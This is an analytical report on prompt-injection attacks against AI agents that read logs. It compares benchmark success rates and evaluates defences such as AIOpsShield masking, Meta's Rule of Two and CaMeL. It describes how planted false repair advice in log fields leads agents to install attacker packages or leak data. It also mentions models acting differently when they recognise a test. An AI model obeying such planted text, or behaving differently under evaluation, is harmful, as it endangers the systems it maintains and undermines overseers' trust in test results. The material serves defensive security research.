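The security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark of 19 scenarios. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6, about 14% against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% against Claude Mythos Preview. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even with 100 attempts.

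Claude models did so well on this benchmark that Anthropic retired it. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed the replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, with Gray Swan and with the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new benchmark has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026 Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the new benchmark, so it presumably did better than Opus 5.

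These results are good, but Anthropic helped build the benchmark, so its models may be better prepared for it than its competitors' models. The attacks also seem to come from a fixed collection, in which case they don't adjust to the model's answers.

Anthropic has also tested attackers who adjust their attacks. In its coding tests, they had 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives success rates of 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. For browsers, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. That figure describes Anthropic's own software and may include its safeguards, so the fair comparison could be with the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 rather than the 31.5%. The result also doesn't establish that Opus 5 is immune. If one in fifty such scenarios were vulnerable, a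 sample of 129 would still contain none of them about 7% of the time.

OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. A direct injection comes from the person typing to the model, while one planted in a log is indirect. The model failed against indirect injections hundreds of times as often. VentureBeat points out that in the tests described in the system card for the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI used only known attacks, planted in outside services that the model could connect to. If OpenAI tested GPT-6 Sol the same way, an attacker who adapts would probably succeed more than 2.87% of the time.

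For Google's Gemini 4, the evidence comes from outside the company. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes its benchmark as the only known one on which any attack has succeeded against a version of the model called Gemini 4 Carbon. The claim promotes PromptArmor's own work, but if it is right, the model resisted every attack in the other benchmarks that included it and was still vulnerable. Canale's simulation suggests the same pattern, since Gemini 4 resisted every fixed text but may have accepted a few false explanations.

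Newer models do not always resist planted instructions better than older ones. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on coding and computer-use tests. However, Mythos 5 had the best result achieved up to that time on Gray Swan's benchmark.

### Why a low rate may not carry over to logs

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study, found that attackers who adapt to a defence usually defeat it, even if it stopped nearly every attack in its developers' tests. Shah cites another 2025 study, by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested. Both studies are older than the models with the best results, and Anthropic's recent figures for adaptive attackers suggest that training has improved since. But OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

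In Fu and colleagues' experiment, models followed the same planted text far more often in a log than in a document. If newer models have a similar weakness, a model that almost never follows planted text on web pages could still follow it much more often in diagnostic data. The developers' benchmarks also mostly measure whether models resist planted instructions to do a new task, not whether they resist false diagnoses like those that fooled Pasquini and colleagues' agents.

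Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that they treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes behaviour. The audit covered general conduct, not planted text, but a model that suspects a test might well be more suspicious of an odd log entry than it would be in ordinary use.

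### One model, 0% and 90%

In 160 trials of *LogJack*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command word for word. Tenet, the security company behind the Ghostjacking demonstrations, reports a 90% success rate against Claude Code running the same model. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* connects this rate to the attack through Cloudflare's firewall log, but Tenet demonstrated that attack on a different coding agent, Cursor.

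Part of the gap comes from how the two tests define success. Shah's 0% counts only the exact planted command, whereas Tenet wanted a harmful change to a company's DNS records and would presumably have counted any command that made that change. Counting any dangerous command raises Shah's rate for Sonnet 4.6 to 19.4%. A measure like Tenet's would therefore have given a rate between 0% and 19.4% on *LogJack*, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

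The tasks and tools probably explain more. Shah's agent was a simple research program with general tools for running commands. Tenet used a finished product and asked it to review problems that a real security service had recorded. In the Cursor demonstration, the agent had one tool for reading Cloudflare's records and another for changing the account's settings, so the repair the attacker wanted was the kind of job the agent was there to do. This combination of tools does not seem very common. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially vulnerable Cloudflare setup, six of them in the Fortune 500.

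Shah and Tenet may also have chosen their attacks differently. Shah used the same 32 records on every model, without tailoring them to Sonnet. Someone preparing a conference demonstration would normally revise the text until it worked and then measure how often it worked. If Tenet did this, both results can be correct, because its 90% is the success rate of one refined attack and Shah's 0% is the average for 32 untailored ones.

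The gap between the 90% success rate in SC Media and Shah's result for Sonnet is probably not due to chance. SC Media doesn't say how many trials the 90% is based on. The 95% confidence interval would be about 55% to nearly 100% for 9 successes in 10 trials, and 82% to 95% for 90 in 100. Both intervals are far above 2.3%, the upper end of Shah's interval for Sonnet.

Unlike Shah, Tenet has a commercial interest in models looking easy to fool. Shah also published the benchmark, which lets other people repeat the test. That is a reason to want more detail from Tenet, including the failed versions of its attack, though not a reason to think that it invented the result. Anthropic has the opposite interest, and its own tests also found Sonnet 4.6 fairly easy to attack in some settings:

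| Test of Sonnet 4.6 | What counted as a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *LogJack*, cloud records | The exact planted command | 0% |
| Agent Red Teaming, 19 scenarios | The attacker's aim, in one attempt | About 14% |
| *LogJack*, cloud records | Any dangerous command | 19.4% |
| Anthropic's browser test, without safeguards | The attacker's aim, per attempt | 50.7% |
| Tenet, Cloudflare's firewall log | Not defined by SC Media | 90% |

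No single number measures how well this model resists planted instructions. To learn its own risk, a company would have to test its own agent with the tools and records it uses at work, and repeat the test after each upgrade. Anthropic reports that the next version, Sonnet 5, resists prompt injection better, so both results may already overstate the danger for companies that have switched to it.

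### What happens when an attacker tries ten times

An attacker who fails once can plant another text. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail, and the attacker succeeds in every other case.

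Claude Opus 4.6 ran the planted command in 8.8% of *LogJack* trials. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.912^10). Sonnet 4.6 never ran the command in 160 trials, but Shah's data cannot rule out a true rate as high as 2.3%. At that rate, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 21% of the time. A model that looks safe in a test of this size could therefore still be a poor choice for an agent that reads strangers' text all day.

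But real attempts are not independent. Suppose that the 14 successes against Opus came from only three of Shah's 32 records, which worked almost every time, and the other 29 never worked. Shah's totals allow this but don't establish it. An attacker who picked one record at random and planted it ten times would have only about a 9% chance of succeeding at least once, because repeating a record that never works doesn't help. Planting ten different records would raise that chance to about two in three, even though the average success rate per attempt is 8.8% in both cases.

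Published results for repeated attacks fall below the formula. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which describes Gray Swan's test with "very strong" attacks:

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
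| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Indirect Prompt Injection | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Successes are concentrated in the easy scenarios, where the attacker needed only one, while repeated attempts at the hard ones keep failing. The gap between the formula and the measured rates is small for ten attempts and large for a hundred or more. The formula therefore usually overestimates how much repeated attempts help, but the measured success rates still rise substantially. Opus 4.5 stopped more than 95% of single attempts but fewer than 40% of attackers who had a hundred attempts.

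Other kinds of dependence between attempts can raise or lower the chance of success. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, which raises the chance above the formula's result. Outsiders writing into a company's logs seldom get that feedback, although they could practise on their own copy of the same agent. Failed attempts can also alert the staff, or the agent itself, as most did in Canale's simulation. When several planted texts reach the model together, they may support one another or look like an attack. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's test, planting several entries lowered the success rate in short logs and raised it in longer ones.

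An attacker can also spread the attempts over many companies. With a success rate of 0.2%, planting a text once at each of 1,000 companies would produce two successes on average. If all of those companies use the same model in the same product, a text that fails at the first company will probably fail at most of the others, and one that works there may work at hundreds.

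## Tests of masking outsiders' text before the model reads it

Pasquini and colleagues report that input sanitization does not stop their attack on repair agents, yet their proposed defence, AIOpsShield, also sanitizes the agent's input. These are consistent because people use "sanitization" for several different operations. AIOpsShield replaces outsiders' text with a neutral label before the agent reads the record. In their tests, no attack succeeded against it, and the agent handled faults almost as well as before. The evidence that the agent still handles faults well is much weaker, because it comes from two kinds of fault unrelated to what outsiders typed.

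### Four operations called sanitization

Suppose a visitor enters a sentence of false repair advice as a username. A developer could do any of four things to the record before a model reads it:

| Operation | What happens to the sentence | What the developer has to know | What the model can still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaping | Special characters become harmless equivalents | Which characters the reading program treats as instructions | The whole sentence |
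| Deleting suspicious words | Words on a list disappear | How attackers phrase their text | Everything not on the list |
| Labelling | Tags and a warning mark it as untrusted | Which fields outsiders can write in | The whole sentence, and the warning |
| Masking | A neutral label replaces it | Which fields outsiders can write in | Only the label |

Escaping text leaves its sentences readable, and deleting suspicious words requires guessing the attacker's wording. The keyword filter that Pandey and Bhujang tested still let some attacks through.

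Labelling and masking both require a developer to find every field that outsiders can write in. Labelling still relies on the model to heed the warning, whereas masking keeps the text from reaching the model, so the protection doesn't depend on the model's ability to resist planted instructions. Pasquini told CyberWire that masking was a "system-like defense rather than an AI defense". A company would not have to retest it each time it changed models, as it would with a defence that depends on training.

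### How AIOpsShield finds outsiders' text

The defender sets up AIOpsShield before putting the agent to work. A program lists the places where the application accepts input by recording the requests a browser sends while somebody uses the site. Developers can add any places it missed. A second program then sends requests to all these places, filling the fields with a harmless marker string.

AIOpsShield next collects the application's logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker. The search includes versions of the marker with different capitalization or in a common encoding. If the marker appears in a record, an outsider could have put text there too.

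For each such record, AIOpsShield derives a template that describes which parts are fixed and which vary. If a record has named fields, as in JSON, a program can derive the template from its structure. For records in looser text, a language model writes a search pattern that matches the whole line and picks out the variable parts. The model also names each part, for example as a timestamp, an error code or a username. AIOpsShield treats the part that contained the marker as untrusted.

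A pattern that fits the marker might fail on real input, which can contain very different characters. AIOpsShield therefore makes five copies of the record, replaces the marker in each with a different random string, and asks the model for one pattern that fits all five. If the pattern fails on any copy, the model gets an error message and tries again. Attackers cannot influence this stage, because the records contain only the defender's own strings. The model can still write a faulty pattern, so Pasquini and colleagues advise having a person check the templates.

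While the agent runs, AIOpsShield compares everything the agent's tools return with the templates. When a record matches a template, AIOpsShield replaces the untrusted parts with labels and passes the rest on unchanged. This requires no changes to the agent or the application.

### A failed login after masking

One example in the paper is a failed login on the test social network. The web server's log entry gives the time, the severity, the script and line number that produced the error, and the reason (the user is not registered). It also quotes the username and the referrer, the address of the page the visitor supposedly came from. The attacker had written a false explanation of the site's errors into both.

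The agent receives the entry with "User#12" as the unregistered user and "Referrer_url#16" as the referrer. The rest of the entry is unchanged from what the server wrote.

The same text always gets the same label, even in later runs. If User#12 has 300 failed logins in a minute, the agent can infer that somebody is trying one name repeatedly. If 300 different labels each have one failed login, somebody is probably working through a list of names. The agent can also check whether the failures began just after a software update. It can't tell whether User#12 stands for a misspelling of a real account name, or whether somebody entered a sentence instead of a name.

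An outsider can still influence the agent through the number and timing of requests. A flood of bad requests might lead the agent to suspect the wrong component. But an attacker cannot use it to specify which package the agent should install, so it is much less useful to them than planted text.

Research on privacy supports using stable labels rather than blanking out the text. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, replaced names and other identifying details in standard tests for language models. On a test of multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text, 0.70 with stable labels and 0.52 when every detail was replaced with the same generic marker. Presumably, giving each person a separate label let the model still follow who did what.

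Stable labels did not help on tasks that required finding facts in supplied documents, where GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. In a question about solar eclipses, the program wrongly replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with labels, and the model chose the wrong answer. The tests did not involve logs, but a template that masked an error code could mislead a repair agent in the same way.

### No successful attacks in the rerun

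The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel booking site and 132 for the online shop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated the attacks that had succeeded in 90% of trials without a defence. None succeeded, because AIOpsShield replaced every planted text before it reached the agent.

The rerun shows that templates built from random strings also work on real planted text, but it is a weaker test of whether the setup finds every field that outsiders can write in. AIOpsShield looks for those fields with the same crawling and request-sending programs that the researchers' attack uses to plant text, so the attacker in the rerun was unlikely to find a route that the defender had missed. A harder test would let a separate team study the defence and then attack it with its own tools. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a survey-style discussion of agent security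 from November 2026, cites the result but does not retest it.

Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get through using a field that no template covers. They consider this unlikely after a thorough setup, because defenders can read the application's source code and attackers usually can't. That access helps, but the defender has to find every field, because an attacker needs only one. Log4j's developers had the source code too, and their first repair still missed a route. A new release may also quote input in a new error message, so a company would have to repeat the setup with each release, perhaps as part of its automated tests.

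Some records may also have too little structure for a template to describe. AIOpsShield alters only what it recognises, so the agent would receive any outsiders' text in those records unmasked. A stricter program could withhold every record that matches no template, but when software fails in a new way, the unfamiliar record may be the one that explains the fault.

The defence also does not cover text that reaches the agent by other routes, such as a malicious tool or a compromised software supplier. It would work poorly for Sentry, where a stranger can write almost the whole error report. Masking everything the stranger might have written would leave the agent with very little to diagnose.

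### What masking cost in diagnosis

In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, Pasquini and Laura Koetzle of the security company RSAC argue that masking works because an application produces a limited, predefined set of records, the records are structured enough to parse, and the agent does not need the outsiders' text. They consider the first two reasons easy to verify and the third less obvious, which is why the researchers tested it.

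The test used 12 of the more than 40 tasks in AIOpsLab, with no attacker. Pasquini and colleagues ran the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 three times on each task without masking and three times with it. Grouping the tasks by what the agent had to do gives these totals:

| Task | Successes without masking | Successes with masking |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Find the faulty component | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
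| Identify the kind of fault | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Repair the fault | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| All tasks | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |

The agent failed one more run with masking than without it, which could easily be chance. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that masking has no significant effect on the agent's usefulness.

The sample is too small to rule out a substantial effect. If all the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a loss of about 26 percentage points to a gain of about 20. The uncertainty from chance is probably smaller than that, because both versions of the agent attempted the same tasks and most tasks had the same outcome every time.

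A larger problem is that the agent never identified the kind of fault, even when it could read everything (third row of the table), so masking could not have lowered its score. Missing text would probably matter most for this task.

The choice of faults limits the result further. One was a wrongly configured network port and the other was a missing user account in a database, and an agent can solve both without reading a visitor's words. The test also left out the online shop, which had the most templates, because AIOpsLab sets its tasks on the social network and the hotel site. The results are good evidence that masking does little harm when a fault comes from the system's own configuration, but they provide almost no evidence about faults that a visitor's input sets off.

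A repeat with a current model would be more informative, since a better agent would have more successes to lose. The cost might also be higher. Deußer and colleagues found that the most capable of their five models lost the most from anonymised text, averaging a drop of 6.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.3 for the weakest model. (A model that does badly to begin with also has less to lose.)

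### Which details engineers need

In *Did We Miss Something Important?*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied the variable parts of log entries, which many analysis tools discard before looking for faults. The 22 Microsoft engineers who responded to their survey rated the importance of these parts at 4.5 out of 5 on average, which might seem to contradict the claim that agents can do without outsiders' text. The engineers also said that the importance of these parts depends on the task.

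But most of these details don't come from outsiders. The engineers valued status codes most. 68% called them usually important, and none called them unimportant. In one set of logs, starting a virtual machine took about 20 seconds on average when the system was healthy and 54 seconds when it was not. AIOpsShield wouldn't mask either the codes or the timings. The survey is therefore a strong argument against masking everything that varies, but a much weaker one against masking only what outsiders write. Some of the categories include both system and outsider text, though. A location, for example, may be a file path set by the system or a web address typed by a visitor.

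Li and colleagues built a tool, VALB, that sorts the variable parts of log entries into ten categories and lets the user keep some of them. It handled an average of 95.5% of entries entirely correctly, ranging from 86% to 100% across 16 sets of logs. That may be good enough for finding faults, but in security the remaining errors could matter a great deal if an attacker can find the kind of entry that the tool gets wrong. A defence also has to know who wrote a value, and the categories only describe what it means.

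People who remove personal data from logs have faced a similar choice for years. In a survey in *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (2024), 76.1% of respondents found it at least moderately challenging to balance privacy with usefulness. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, warns that heavy redaction can remove important signals. It also notes that many systems both mask text and extract selected details in a structured form.

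### Security investigations need the words

Agents need outsiders' text most in security work. An investigator looking at failed logins wants to know which names the visitor tried. Generic names suggest an automated scan, while the names of real employees suggest inside information or a stolen list. In an attempted SQL injection, the text of the request is the attack. *Assessing Data Usefulness for Failure Analysis in Anonymized System Logs* (2018) gives a simpler case, pointing out that logs without usernames are useless for working out what each user did.

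Stable labels preserve some of this evidence. An agent could still count attempts, link them to an address and see that the same unknown name appeared on two servers, but it could not judge what the visitor was looking for.

Manivannan and Alharthi, who designed an agent to investigate intruders in a decoy storage area, propose keeping the visitor's text but separating it from the fields that the cloud provider writes. Software would shorten and escape the text, then place it in a clearly marked region that the model's instructions describe as data. The programs that link related events would compare salted hashes, which are scrambled fingerprints that match when the original texts match, and would never read the text directly.

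This combines escaping and labelling, so the model would still read the attacker's words and could still treat them as true. Manivannan and Alharthi have specified these protections but have not built most of them. They also propose a test that would record separately whether planted text appears in the agent's report, whether the model acts on it, and whether it uses a tool it shouldn't. They want the text to appear in the report, because "suppressing evidence is its own failure". A test that counted any appearance of planted text as a success for the attacker would therefore penalise an agent that investigates well.

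Another approach is to have ordinary software search the original text instead of the model. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, in which a model learns a log's format from sample lines and then writes code to search the log. For logs that include untrusted sources, the paper suggests removing suspected attackers' text from the samples and having a person review the code. The model would then rarely read an outsider's words, but the analyst would still see them in the results. This works for listing every username tried from one address, but not for explaining what the visitor was trying to do.

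If the model has to judge the outsiders' words themselves, most of the protection has to come from something other than masking. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a design for responding to security alerts in which one program screens the text going to and from the model, and another allows only approved commands.

### Bugs that depend on unusual input

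Some ordinary bugs occur only when a user enters a particular value. In *Anonymizing Test Data in Android* (2024), Masserini, Ginelli and colleagues collected 19 such bugs from 17 Android apps. One app crashed when a user edited a task with an apostrophe in its name, another when a weight contained a comma, and a third when a user entered a birthday on 29 February. If masking replaced these values with labels, an agent would have trouble explaining the crashes.

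The agent might still be able to partly diagnose the problem. If every crash involves User#12 and other users have no trouble, the agent can infer that something about the value behind that placeholder is responsible. It could then ask an engineer to look at the original value, or have a program repeat the request in a test environment without showing the value to the model.

A masking program could also describe the text without quoting it. Masserini and colleagues studied a technique that discards letters and digits but keeps special characters, because these often cause faults and reveal almost nothing about the original value. A label could record that the value masked as User#12 is nine characters long and contains an apostrophe. In MITRE's example, a program expects a number and receives "twenty-one", so knowing that the value contained letters would be enough to diagnose the error.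 An attacker could not insert false repair advice into such a description if a fixed program wrote it by choosing from a short list of properties.

Such descriptions would help with only some faults. About half of the 19 bugs involved a particular punctuation mark, but others depended on a date or an amount. If a bug was triggered by 29 February, the label "valid date" would hide the cause. For a field that should contain a date or a number, the program could check that it does and then pass the value through, since a valid date cannot contain an instruction. Free text, such as a customer's note, remains difficult. Masserini and colleagues also found that no single technique was best for every situation. They chose bugs that depended on users' input, so their collection doesn't show how often an agent would encounter one.

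### Keeping the original for people

AIOpsShield alters only the copy that the agent receives and leaves the stored record intact, so an engineer who reviews a diagnosis can look up exactly what the visitor typed. This makes masking much easier to justify than deleting the text when the application writes the log, because a mistake in a template may hide a clue from the agent but does not erase it from the company's records.

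Staff also need the original to investigate an attack on the agent. If an agent proposes a strange repair, they can search the stored records for planted text and find out whether a template missed it. Staff should probably decide when to reveal a masked value, because an agent that could unmask text whenever it seemed useful would soon be reading the attacker's words again.

Keeping the original log entries leaves planted text where other software can read it. AIOpsShield protects only an agent that reads the logs through it. A coding agent with direct access to the same log store would receive the full text, as would a chatbot if an engineer pasted an original entry into it.

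## Tests and arguments about limiting what an agent may do

Masking fails if an outsider's text reaches the agent through a field nobody thought to mask, and training fails if the model then believes the text. An interpretation limit is a rule on what a component may do because of text it has read, and it should still hold after both failures. Log4j's maintainers could set such a limit with little loss by removing message lookups, but an agent that repairs servers needs the power to change those servers.

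In tests, the strictest limits stopped nearly every attack. They also kept agents from finishing most tasks in which the next step depended on what the agent had just read, as is usually the case when finding the cause of a fault.

### Five limits on an agent's powers

An agent with read-only access can search logs and metrics but has no tool for changing anything. Narrow credentials let it make only certain changes, such as restarting one service. Restricted outbound connections let the agent's machine contact only the addresses on a list, so the agent cannot download packages from other servers or send data to them. A command check is a program that blocks any command the agent proposes that breaks a rule. Finally, the agent can be required to wait for a person to approve each action.

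An agent without the password to a database cannot delete the database, however convincing the planted text is. Restricting an agent's connections also works even if the text misleads the model. The main drawback is upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing, which means running an agent in an isolated environment, safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Some products leave sandboxing to the user. The security company Sophos notes that OpenClaw isolates its tools only if the user turns this on, and that OpenClaw's documentation calls the isolation "not a perfect security boundary".

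A command check can easily recognise a command to delete a database, but the details of an ordinary command are harder to judge. *PlanGuard* (2026) describes a check that compares an agent's actions with a plan made from the user's request alone. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in an email, the check can confirm that the user wanted a payment, but not that the amount and account are correct. The same problem arises when an engineer asks an agent to install whatever is missing, because the request doesn't specify the package.

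### One false repair and three agents

Suppose an attacker visiting an online shop gets a false explanation for the shop's errors into its logs. The explanation blames a missing component and recommends a package that the attacker controls, and the model treats this as true.

A deceived agent that can only read will report the wrong cause but leave the servers unchanged. Staff may then lose hours on the wrong problem while a real fault continues, or mistake an intrusion for a routine failure. The report can also mislead another agent that can act, as happened when Sentry's Seer passed a planted fix to Cursor. An agent that can read private data and open web addresses can leak the data without changing anything, so read-only agents also need restricted network connections.

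If the agent can only propose a repair, it gives an engineer a plausible diagnosis and perhaps a ready-to-run command. The attack's success then depends on the engineer's decision, which Pasquini and colleagues did not test.

If the agent can execute commands, it installs the package, which then runs with the agent's permissions. Restricting downloads to the company's own package store would stop this repair, and narrow credentials would reduce the damage if the package were installed anyway. Neither would necessarily stop the other two repairs that Pasquini and colleagues tested, installing an older version with a known flaw and weakening a configuration, because a repair agent may need permission to roll back releases and change settings. Fixed rules could help, because a program can check whether a version has a published vulnerability, or refuse to turn off encryption, without reading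 the log that prompted the change. But someone has to write and maintain these rules, and they will delay an engineer who has a good reason to break one during an outage.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use coding agents, suggests that agents should provide checkpoints and a way to undo actions, so that developers don't have to catch every problem beforehand. Undoing a bad setting may repair most of the harm, but if an agent installs software that steals a password, uninstalling it won't make the password secret again.

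### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple test. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check.

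An agent that reads a public website's logs and repairs its production servers has all three properties. The company could mask the untrustworthy input, as AIOpsShield does, or restrict the agent to a test copy without private data. It could also prevent the agent from making changes and contacting outsiders. One of Meta's own examples, a coding agent with access to production systems, keeps its powers but reads only data filtered by author. For logs, such a filter would have to check individual fields, not whole entries.

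The rule is meant to prevent the most severe outcomes. Meta says that following it does not prevent less severe ones, such as misinformation in the agent's answer, and that a user may still blindly confirm a warning. A model working as a security analyst could therefore follow the rule and still call an intrusion harmless.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways of building agents that come close to this. The last column applies each to diagnostic data:

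| Pattern | How it works | Use with logs |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Starting a standard test when an engineer asks for it |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Fetching yesterday's errors and sending a summary to a named engineer |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models read one item each and return restricted answers, which another component combines | Counting the entries that report a timeout |
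| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, which alone reads untrusted text | Placing an extract in a report without the first model reading it |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | The same, with loops and conditions |
| Context minimisation | Software removes text the model no longer needs, such as the user's request | Little, since it mainly protects against hostile users |

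Each pattern makes the agent less flexible. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a software engineering agent, an isolated model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, whose names might be limited to 30 characters. The agent then doesn't see the explanations and examples that a programmer would want. A similar design for logs might pass on only the time, the component and an error code.

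They think general-purpose agents built on the current class of language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and advise companies to build agents for specific applications instead. That advice is practical for a company that wants an agent to restart stalled services, but less so for one that wants an agent to investigate any fault.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known system of the "code, then execute" kind. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

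1. A planning model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, with steps to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder.
2. Conventional software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a value of a fixed type, here an email address. The planning model never sees the answer.
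4. The software labels every value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its labels, so the address counts as untrusted because the email does.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow messages only to known contacts. For any other address, the software can ask the user.

Planted text in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before the email was opened. But the text could make the second model return the attacker's address. Willison's original design had no defence against this, and CaMeL's labels and policies deal with it. Planted text can still change the content of a message if the policy allows untrusted text there.

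In the online shop example, the planning model might write a program that reads the logs, has the second model name the missing package, and installs that package. The label would show that the name came from a log, and a policy could block the installation for that reason. Protection against the false repair would then depend on the policy, because the original plan already included an installation.

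### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Several groups have rerun CaMeL on newer tests. *Trident* (2026), which introduces a rival system, compared it with an undefended agent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, and on ReplanInject, a new set of 45 tasks that mostly leave part of the plan to outside text. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, used 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent also had to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Completion rates are for runs without an attack:

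| Test and model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ReplanInject, GPT-4.1 | About 86% | 7.4% | 68.1% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) likewise found no successful attack in 629 attempts, with 29.9% of AgentDojo's tasks completed. CaMeL is consistently secure across these tests, but it becomes less useful as more of the plan depends on what the agent reads. Its perfect security score on AgentDyn means little because it completed none of the tasks.

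In the second row, Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, and adding CaMeL halved the number of completed tasks without measurably improving security. However, these were fixed attacks of a well-known type, and models that resist those have still accepted false explanations or given in to attackers who adapt. The case for CaMeL depends on how well it protects the agent when the model fails to resist an attack.

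Much of the lost usefulness may come from the policies rather than the advance planning. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. Adding policies reduced the number completed from 16 to 6 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 17 to 5 with GPT-5.4. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on 112 professional tasks that several agents shared. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models can write better plans, but they cannot complete a task if a policy forbids a necessary step.

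Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. They gave each of three cooperating agents its own copy of CaMeL and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent never read the text, but inserted it into a request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The team's fix sends data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner cannot read. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy for each agent and never with the fix.

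*CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design by checking a plan before it runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The agents' plans contained about 40 branches on average, to cover what might appear on the screen. An attacker could not add a branch but could use misleading content to steer the agent into an unsuitable one.

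### The objection that diagnosis is open-ended

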